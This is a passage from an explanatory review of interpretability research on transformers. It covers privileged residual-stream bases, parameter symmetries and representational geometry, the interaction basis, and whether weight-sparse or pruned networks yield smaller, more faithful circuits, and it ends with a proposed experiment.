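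In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of the AI company Anthropic looked for the cause by studying a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. If a feature pointed in a random direction, each coordinate would typically hold about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 2.8%, of its size. Instead, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached values beyond 6 at some point in a test batch.

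If feature directions were random, the kurtosis of each token's coordinates should be 3, as in a normal distribution. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations. The large values therefore depended on the original axes.

Elhage and colleagues then considered three possible causes:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike left the extreme values in place or made them slightly more extreme.
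- Computers round numbers, and rounding errors might be smaller if large and small features use different coordinates. But rotating the trained model's matrices barely changed its loss. Models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the other components also performed as well as the original.
- The Adam optimiser scales the update of each parameter separately, so it depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues had no direct test of this, but it was the strongest remaining candidate.

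In the models trained with rotations, when every component used the same rotation, the extreme values appeared in the coordinates in which the components computed instead of in the residual stream. Only small traces of the effect remained when each component had a different rotation. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the components sharing a set of axes.

*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains why the optimiser could matter. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and reverse the rotation, SGD gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. For example, suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction $(3,4)$. SGD moves in that direction whichever axes we use. Adam's first step changes each parameter by about the same amount, so it moves in the direction $(1,1)$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the steepest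 direction becomes $(-0.71,4.95)$ and Adam moves along $(-1,1)$, which is $(0,1.41)$ in the original coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues stress that they have not proved Adam is responsible. Whatever the cause, the special coordinates seem to be a side effect of training, because models without them in the residual stream performed just as well. A coordinate can also stand out without having a meaning that people can understand, and Elhage and colleagues did not establish what the extreme values represent.

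### One function with many internal geometries

Researchers often avoid the rotation problem by comparing activations with one another. The inner product of two activation vectors measures how similarly a layer responds to two inputs, and it doesn't change if both vectors rotate together. Neuroscientists use tables of these similarities to compare networks with brains. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that surplus neurons can change even these similarities without affecting the network's output.

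They study networks with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x+b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron $j$, $a_j$ contains its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear activation function. The symmetries they consider include rescaling, duplicate neurons, and groups of neurons whose effects cancel. All of these affect the activations through just three operations, which add a feature, duplicate one, or scale one.

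Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on inputs A and B and 0 on input C. The inner product is 1 between A and B and 0 between A and C, so A looks more similar to B than to C. Now add a neuron with outgoing weight zero, whose activations are 3 on A and C and 0 on B. The network's output stays the same, but the inner product between A and C rises to 9, while that between A and B stays at 1. Anyone comparing the activations would now conclude that the network treats A as more similar to C.

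For ReLU and similar functions, the full table of similarities is

$$H^\top H=\underbrace{\sum_\ell \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top}_{\text{essential}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \gamma'_k\, u_ku_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

Each column of $H$ contains the layer's activations for one input. The vectors $f_\ell$ are features whose contribution to the output no symmetry can remove, while the vectors $u_k$ come from neurons that are constant or whose nonlinear effects cancel. Rescaling can set each $\gamma$ to any positive value, so the network's function does not determine how prominent a feature is in the network's activations.

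Theiss and colleagues measure how closely such a table can correlate with a fixed reference, such as a table from brain recordings. They prove that the range of possible correlations widens with every added neuron until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If the $P$ test inputs are affinely independent (no input is a weighted average of the others, allowing negative weights), these limits are a near-perfect match and near-perfect mismatch. Reaching them takes at most $P(P-1)/2-1$ neurons beyond the minimum, or 4,949 for 100 images.

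One example is the XOR task, in which a network has to detect whether two inputs of $+1$ or $-1$ have different signs. Of 1,000 ReLU networks trained with two hidden neurons, 296 reached a very low loss. These fell into six types of solution in two families. One family uses only the difference between the inputs, and the other only their sum. All six types can solve the task, but the similarity tables of the two families were nearly uncorrelated.

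A wider network's geometry can be unrelated to the function it computes. Theiss and colleagues show that networks can compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated tables, or different functions with highly correlated tables. Their step-by-step example adds a neuron by hand, which proves that such networks exist but not that training often produces them. Training can leave surplus features, though, as it did in Sareen and colleagues' student networks.

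The result is also relevant to the argument that large networks should resemble one another because hard tasks allow fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues reply that the range of possible representations need not shrink if networks grow as their tasks get harder.

### When weight decay fixes the geometry

A preference for small weights can remove much of this ambiguity. Theiss and colleagues consider the versions of a network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases among all those that symmetry connects. If the layer has enough neurons and the essential features can reproduce the function with no leftover linear part, these versions have no auxiliary features, and each essential feature's prominence depends on its contribution to the output. One further condition makes the similarity table unique at any width. All six XOR solutions meet both conditions.

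In the example with inputs A, B and C, the added neuron's incoming weights don't affect the output. Weight decay would shrink them to zero, and the similarity between A and C would return to zero. The proof uses the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights that turns weight decay into an L1 penalty for factored weights.

But minimising the sum of squared weights doesn't determine the number of neurons. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 2 has a sum of squares of 8. Replacing it with two copies, each with its weights divided by $\sqrt2$, preserves that sum, the output and the similarities between the hidden representations of different inputs, but uses one more neuron than the function needs.

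This problem is milder than the mixing that rotation causes. For tanh and several other activation functions, Theiss and colleagues prove that every feature of the smallest equivalent network also appears in the larger ones, though its scale may differ. For ReLU, at least one neuron must remain for each essential boundary between on and off. Surplus neurons can still add clutter around these features. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and other networks may compute the same function without being connected by these symmetries.

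### Three kinds of redundancy that can hide structure

If redundancy only hides the structure, researchers might recover it by finding a description that doesn't change when idle parameters change. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of such freedom in trained networks:

- Activations can be linearly dependent. If $h_2=2h_1$ on all the data, a neuron with incoming weights $(3,1)$ receives $5h_1$, and so does one with weights $(1,2)$.
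- Gradients can be linearly dependent. If later layers use only $h_1+h_2$, increasing $h_1$ and decreasing $h_2$ by the same amount has no effect, so the weights into the two neurons have some freedom to change.
- Several ReLU neurons can switch on for exactly the same data. Within that group, the activation function no longer separates the neurons.

The last case can bring back the mixing that ReLU normally prevents. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the inputs to two ReLUs that are always positive together and negative together, and suppose the next layer computes $3z_1+4z_2$ when both are on. We can replace them with neurons that receive $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1+2z_2$, which switch on for the same data. With outgoing weights of 2 and 1, these neurons also produce $3z_1+4z_2$. The original neurons may have been easier to read, but the network behaves the same on these data with either pair.

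Bushnaq and colleagues also propose a way to count the parameters that matter. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings whose outputs have a mean squared difference from the network's outputs below $\epsilon$. The effective number of parameters is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}(\epsilon)=2\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

If only one parameter $w$ matters and the difference is $w^2$, the acceptable values of $w$ run from $-\sqrt\epsilon$ to $\sqrt\epsilon$. Their volume is $2\sqrt\epsilon$, which gives an effective count of 1. Idle parameters only multiply the volume by a constant, so they leave the count unchanged. The model $y=uvx$ has two parameters, but its effective count near $(u,v)=(2,3)$ is also 1.

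The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for small differences that training hasn't removed, but how to choose it is an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models with redundant parameters, which predicts that learning favours solutions with lower effective parameter counts. This would support the view that overparameterised networks learn simpler functions than their size suggests, but a low count doesn't identify the units in which a person could read the function.

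### The interaction basis

To find those units, Bushnaq and colleagues propose an interaction basis, a new set of axes for each layer that removes the freedom due to dependent activations and gradients. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed and tested a version that considers each layer's effect on the next one. It has two main steps:

1. In each layer, find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, known as principal components. Drop directions with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
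2. Starting near the output and working backwards, measure how a small change in each direction affects the next layer on every example. Rotate the axes to match the strongest independent effects, drop directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by their importance.

This method can undo the rotation in the 45-degree example. If the two features vary independently and equally, the activations have the same variance in every direction, so the first step finds no preferred direction. The second step recovers the original features because the next layer multiplies one by 2 and the other by 4. If the next layer multiplied both by 3, every rotation would fit equally well and the method could not identify the original features.

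The method does not handle the mixing of ReLU neurons that switch on together or search directly for the axes with the fewest connections. Bushnaq and colleagues say the second step gives the sparsest interactions for a single example, but they have not proved it always does so for a whole dataset.

They compared the new axes with ordinary principal components in four networks: a transformer trained on modular addition, a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier, and two language models, GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M. To measure sparsity, they estimated how strongly each feature affected each feature in the next layer and removed the weakest interactions until performance fell below a set level. Interactions counted as sparser when the network needed fewer of them.

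On the modular addition and CIFAR-10 networks, the method isolated features that affected the output better than principal components did. In the CIFAR-10 network, its features also interacted more sparsely than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret some features in both networks using the interaction graphs. These results support their idea that removing redundancy can reveal structure, although on modular addition the features were only about as interpretable as principal components.

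Interactions in the language models were sometimes sparser than with principal components, but they remained relatively dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form is not suitable for large language models.

Superposition may explain the weak results. In superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis. The method assumes that this doesn't happen, an assumption Bushnaq and colleagues chose to test because it is simpler than the alternative. The results don't prove that superposition is the cause, because the method may also have missed a better set of axes.

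### Using sparsity to choose the axes

Sparsity can sometimes choose between versions that rotation symmetry leaves tied. In the 45-degree example, the absolute values of all eight weights add up to

$$8\,(|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|)$$

after a rotation by an angle $\theta$. The total is 8 without a rotation and 11.3 at 45 degrees. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the version with single-feature neurons, even though weight decay is indifferent. The only equally good alternatives swap the neurons or change their signs, which doesn't mix the features. If both outputs multiplied their feature by 3, the total would follow the same formula, so sparsity would also settle the case that the interaction basis cannot.

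How overparameterisation affects the axes depends on how the redundancy is added. An ordinary product of two matrices leaves the axes between them free to rotate, even with weight decay. Factoring each weight separately makes weight decay act like an L1 penalty, which ties the solution to the original axes.

Sparse activations can also help identify axes. Suppose two features have equal strength and are rarely present together. Most active examples then lie along one of two lines, and the sum of the absolute activations is smallest when the axes match those lines. An example of length 1 has coordinates $(1,0)$ on the matching axes and $(0.71,0.71)$ after a 45-degree rotation. But if the features follow independent normal distributions with equal variance, the activations look the same after any rotation, so their distribution can't be used to identify the original axes.

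Any single linear layer becomes diagonal if we can choose separate rotations for its inputs and outputs, even if its weights are random, so finding a sparse basis for one layer reveals little about what it has learned. Sparsity is more informative if the same axes give sparse connections to both the previous layer and the next one, across many inputs. The interaction graphs impose this condition, and in the language models the connections between features remained dense.

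## Whether sparse networks are easier to understand

Small language models trained with very few non-zero weights have smaller circuits than dense ones, and people have worked out a handful of them in detail. Image models pruned after ordinary training show no similar gain in interpretability. This is probably mostly because their zeros appear after training rather than during it, but the experiments differ in other ways too. None of these models became sparse through redundancy or symmetry, so these experiments test only whether sparsity makes networks easier to understand.

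### Training with a fixed number of connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each AdamW step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and steadily reduced the number of weights they kept until about halfway through training. Training determined where the connections went, but not how many there were.

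The optimiser keeps computing updates for every weight, so a weight at zero can become nonzero again if its next update is large enough, whereas factored weights can get stuck at zero.

Gao and colleagues expected sparse weights to make a network easier to understand, because a neuron with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many channels of the residual stream. They also limited the number of active nodes at several points in each layer. A separate dense table recorded which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights didn't have to store that information.

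### How much smaller the circuits are

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues attach a switch to every node and train the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The search removes nodes only to find the circuit and doesn't change the trained weights.

They compared a sparse model and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Freezing every node outside a circuit at its average activation preserved performance on the task, while freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged it. By this test, the circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary for the task.

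The size of the gap depends on what one counts. Gao and colleagues count edges, and a sparse model has fewer edges between the same nodes. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model with one weight in ten non-zero has 10. Some of the 16-fold difference could come from this alone.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories, counting nodes rather than edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the advantage does not depend on counting edges, though it may be less than 16-fold and may vary by task.

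### A circuit with nine edges

The clearest example is the circuit that closes a string of text in Python with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quote mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
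2. A later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, then takes an average of the "values" there, weighted by how well query and key match. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value.

For example, suppose the match score is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The head's weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so the opening quote gets $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 94%. If the value is $+1$ for a double quote, $-1$ for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the output is $+0.94$ or $-0.94$, and its sign determines the closing mark.

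The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. Some but not all of its nodes have exactly the same meaning across the full range of training text.

### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

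Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict the model's mistakes, which is close to the test that Barez and colleagues propose. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the circuit classifies both correctly. But a nested list of 20 tokens also has an average of 0.1, so the circuit should mistake it for a flat one. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake by raising a flat list's average to 0.2.

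Both tricks caused the model to make errors. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so this weakness wasn't specific to sparse training. Correctly predicting these errors is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count.

Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied because the circuits looked simple. Even so, the main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the explanation add another 1,217. They could only partly interpret the computation in the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

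### Sparsity, width and capability

With the total size of the model fixed, more zero weights gave smaller circuits but a worse loss on ordinary code. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both. Gao and colleagues point out that the wider model has more ways to place its connections and fewer connections per neuron. Doubling both dimensions of a matrix without adding non-zero weights halves the average number per neuron.

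This agrees with Kong and colleagues' finding that spreading the same weights over more neurons helps separate features. It is some of the best evidence that extra neurons can help interpretability, but the benefit depends on a rule that keeps nearly all the extra weights at zero.

A change that makes a model easier to understand in one respect can make it harder to understand in another. Gao and colleagues tested whether "on" and "off" were enough to explain each node's activation by replacing it with one of two fixed values. At a given total size, this worked better in models with more non-zero weights, although their circuits were larger. Training for longer also lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

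The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues have found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect to be able to train leading models this way.

### Whether the circuits match what the model does

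A circuit can be small and readable without being faithful, meaning that it reaches the answer in a different way from the full model. Drori found several signs of this in sparse models:

- The search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word after a short sentence had to be "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The circuit had about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10.
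- In the full model, one attention head looked mainly at the name. In the circuit, the same head looked equally at every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining values were nearly zero away from names.
- Some nodes changed roles. One that separated questions from statements in the circuit did not do so in the full model.

The most worrying result is that a circuit can do well on the inputs used to find it but follow a different rule from the full model, so it can fail on new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun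 an average probability of 81%, so it must have used the first rule. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those found only the second rule.

Normalisation probably explains part of the problem. Removing most nodes shrinks the activations, and the normalisation step scales up whatever remains. If the activations shrink to a tenth of their size, normalisation multiplies them by about ten, so a small contribution can decide the answer. Holding the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. It also improved the results on same-gender names in one model but worsened them in another.

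Drori concludes that the circuit search is at fault and does not reject sparse training. The criticism also applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because they set deleted nodes to their average values, while Drori set them to zero. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori now suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, even though these would need about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires performance to stay the same when a node takes any value that the explanation treats as equivalent. The bracket predictions are reassuring because they held in the full model, but the 16-fold figure depends on the circuit search.

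### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this problem in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by removing a single weight from the full model and seeing which predictions change. A language model then looks at the places where the weight matters most and writes up to 100 short Python rules for when it should matter.

Two checks decide whether a rule is good. Recovery measures how much of the damage disappears when the weight is put back only where the rule applies. Inverse measures how much disappears when it is put back everywhere else. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss only 0.0001 above normal, recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0009 above normal, inverse is 10%. The score is

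$$\min(\text{recovery},\;1-\text{inverse}),$$

which is 0.9 here. A weight passes at 0.75 or above, provided that the rule applies to no more than half of the text. A rule that applied at random to half of the text would score about 0.5.

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passed easily with the rule that the current word is "import" or "from", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed in each of four models. In the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

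| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The dense story model is the best control because it has the same architecture and training data as the sparse one. The gap between the two widens from less than twofold in the first column to more than sixfold in the last. The abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Another version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, the rates for one new sample.

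The exact percentages depend heavily on the method. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted them by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The form of the rules also affects the scores. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored $-0.98$, while a rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

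This is good evidence that individual weights are more meaningful in sparse models than in dense ones. But 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if zeros are counted, since a zero weight does nothing. By that standard, a network could become more interpretable just by having more zeros, even if its non-zero weights were no easier to explain.

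The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Most only list particular tokens, and they don't explain how weights work together. Some detailed cases are more informative. A neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine non-zero inputs, several of which respond to numbers of a particular length. Another, which seems to detect verbs of speech, has separate weights that respond to "said" and "whispered", and others that suppress it for "thought" and "believed".

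### Pruning a network that is already trained

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether setting weights to zero is enough to make a network easier to understand. The study used DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mainly with a method called Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of size and typical input. Zhang then trained the pruned models further to recover accuracy, and gave an unpruned copy the same training to separate the effect of pruning from that of further training.

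The circuits are groups of nodes that reproduce the model's decision about one class, such as "American alligator". Zhang adapted Gao and colleagues' search and added safeguards. Circuits had to match the model's decisions rather than the correct labels. Zhang also prevented normalisation from scaling up the remaining activations in the way Drori described, and compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well, since a less accurate circuit can be smaller.

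| Measure | Dense | Dense, further training | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of the weights into groups | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Share of nodes in a class circuit | 15.0% | about 15.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of surviving weights in a class circuit | 22.8% | not compared | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| How well neurons pick out a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

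Pruning separated the weights more cleanly into groups with few connections between them, but it did not make the circuits smaller relative to the network. Circuits contained about three times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and nine times fewer at 90%, but the whole network had shrunk by about as much. At 70% sparsity, a circuit contained 24.2% of the remaining weights, or 7.3% of the original weights. In the dense model, a circuit contained 22.8% of the weights.

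These circuits seem to contain what the models rely on. In a separate test without further training, Zhang pruned 70% of the weights, then restored the pruned weights inside each class's original circuit. With Wanda as the pruning method, this undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For the alligator class, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

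The pruned model's neurons and sparse autoencoder features also did not become better at picking out classes. Its neurons looked worse than the original model's, but neurons looked even worse after further training without pruning. Maps of the pixels behind a decision were scored using the model's confidence as pixels were removed. On this measure, the maps beat a random order of pixels by 0.18 in the dense model, 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%.

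Older pruning studies also found no gain. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, counted the units in a ResNet-50 that matched concepts people recognise. The number stayed the same until they had removed more than 90% of the weights. Zhang cites a 2024 study by von Rad and Seuffert that found the units of pruned image classifiers no easier to interpret. These results are less severe than the collapse reported in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, but all of them are evidence against the idea that removing surplus weights reveals clearer units.

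### Why the results differ

Zhang suggests that a network trained under a sparsity limit can organise its computation around that limit. Pruning instead removes weights from a computation that a dense network has already organised, and keeps the same neurons. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence from both sides, but Zhang presents it as a hypothesis.

The amount and form of the sparsity also differ. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000, while Zhang's keep at least 100 in 1,000. Gao and colleagues also widened their models as they added zeros, which Zhang did not do. Removing 90% of the weights in Zhang's models had already reduced accuracy on photographs from 84% to about 62%, so reaching Gao and colleagues' sparsity by pruning would be hard.

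Another possibility is that images are harder to explain than code. A person can define the quote-mark task exactly, but recognising an alligator may require many weak clues. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes, while the circuit for a typical photograph class has about 11,000. Yet two results suggest that vision models can have compact circuits. Zhang cites convolutional networks trained to separate into groups, which had smaller class circuits than ordinary ones. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found circuits in an unpruned vision transformer that kept fewer than 10% of the edges and almost all of the accuracy. These were about ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from the best existing method, so the choice of search method can affect circuit size almost as much as the difference between models that Gao and colleagues measured.

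Part of the disagreement comes from whether circuits are measured in weights or nodes. In the same set of models, Zhang's pruned circuits look much simpler than the dense ones when measured in weights, but no simpler when measured in nodes. This doesn't explain everything, because Drori found fewer nodes in the circuits of most sparse language models. But Drori's circuits lacked Zhang's safeguard against normalisation. Without it, Zhang's dense circuits lost far more accuracy in reproducing their model than the 90%-pruned ones did, which made the pruned circuits look smaller. The same bias may have inflated the advantage of sparse models in Drori's results.

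The experiments can't yet show whether the timing of sparsity or the type of data explains the smaller circuits. Testing this would require adding a vision transformer trained with sparse weights from the start and a language model pruned to the same sparsity after dense training. If only the models trained with sparse weights had smaller circuits, timing would be the better explanation. If both language models had smaller circuits and neither vision model did, the type of data would be the better explanation.

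### Looking for small circuits in dense models

Because sparse training takes so much compute, researchers also look for small circuits in models that already exist. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. Switching the sparse model's channel for quote type from double to single made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect.

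Sparse weights may not be necessary for understanding a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons in language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. A few neurons can be enough for one task even if each has thousands of connections, although this doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning.

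Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead factor the weights of a trained model. They approximate a dense matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ in which both factors are mostly zeros:

$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_h\|hW-hAB\|^2\quad\text{with at most }K\text{ non-zero entries in }A\text{ and }B,$$

where $h$ is the input to the layer on sample text. The space between $A$ and $B$ contains new units. Each one reads from a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs, and researchers can switch it off like a neuron.

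Factoring alone does not determine the new units, as in the rotation example of the previous section, and limiting the number of non-zero entries helps to choose among the possibilities. Yan and colleagues tested this by comparing their method with two exact but dense factorisations, one based on random axes. Both dense factorisations needed more edges to preserve performance on the same tasks, which suggests that the benefit came from sparsity rather than from the extra factors.

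On GPT-2 and models from the Qwen family with up to 27 billion parameters, sparse factors also gave circuits with fewer edges than those from two methods that train a separate representation. Part of this difference again comes from how edges are counted. The GPT-2 matrix they studied has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a unit in a dense factorisation has 3,840 edges. A sparse factorisation with half as many non-zero entries as the original matrix, spread over 768 units, has an average of 1,536 edges per unit. Yan and colleagues also report that their circuits needed fewer units, which this calculation doesn't explain. A unit with 1,536 edges is still harder to read than the string circuit, which has nine.

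Replacing all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in GPT-2 raised its loss to 3.90. Further training of the non-zero values lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with equally sparse weights reached almost the same loss, 3.45, but the further training used less than 1% as much text. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two tasks, but on two others only the factored model's circuits were clearly necessary for its performance. This is a limited comparison with Gao and colleagues' approach, because the models were only about 68% sparse and the one trained from scratch had no limit on its activations.

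There is less evidence about what the units mean. Yan and colleagues examined six highly ranked units in a number-comparison task, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has one meaning. Even so, the smaller circuits complicate the timing explanation, because the factors became sparse after dense training. Sparsity added later may help if it creates new units instead of deleting connections between the old ones.

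### The missing test of both links

Existing experiments leave open whether the sparsity that comes from redundancy helps people understand a network. Ziyin and Wang, and separately Kolb and colleagues, tested whether redundancy causes sparsity, but they measured sparsity and accuracy without examining what the surviving weights do. The experiments in this section examined what weights or circuits do, but the researchers imposed the zeros directly. Yan and colleagues come closest to connecting redundancy, sparsity and ease of understanding, but they used an explicit limit to produce the zeros, so their results don't test whether redundancy causes sparsity.

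One experiment could test this by training the same small transformer on Python code in five ways:

1. with each weight split into two or three factors and weight decay on the factors
2. with an L1 penalty on ordinary weights and an update rule that can set them exactly to zero
3. with Gao and colleagues' rule of keeping only the largest weights
4. densely, then pruned and trained further
5. densely, with no pruning

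The four sparse models should have the same number of non-zero weights, and all five models should have about the same loss. Researchers could then compare the circuits by both nodes and edges. For this comparison, they should hold normalisation fixed and use circuits that are equally faithful to their models. They could also score individual weights and test whether explanations help people predict mistakes on new code.

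If the factored model did as well as the one that kept the largest weights, and better than the pruned one, both links would hold in this setting. Comparing it with the L1 model would show whether the redundancy itself mattered, since in theory the L1 model has the same minima as the two-factor model. If both were equally readable, the extra factors would be useful mainly for reaching a sparse solution. Researchers could test the role of symmetry by training another factored copy with syre, which removes the symmetry between factors. That copy should lose many of its zeros, along with any gain in interpretability.

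The main difficulty is making the factored transformer sparse enough. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models have a compression ratio of about 1,000, well above what Kolb and colleagues achieved without losing much accuracy. AdamW may make such sparsity harder to reach. Some zeros may also depend only on the starting values, so before interpreting the circuits, researchers would need to repeat the training from different starting values and check whether the same kinds of connection remain.
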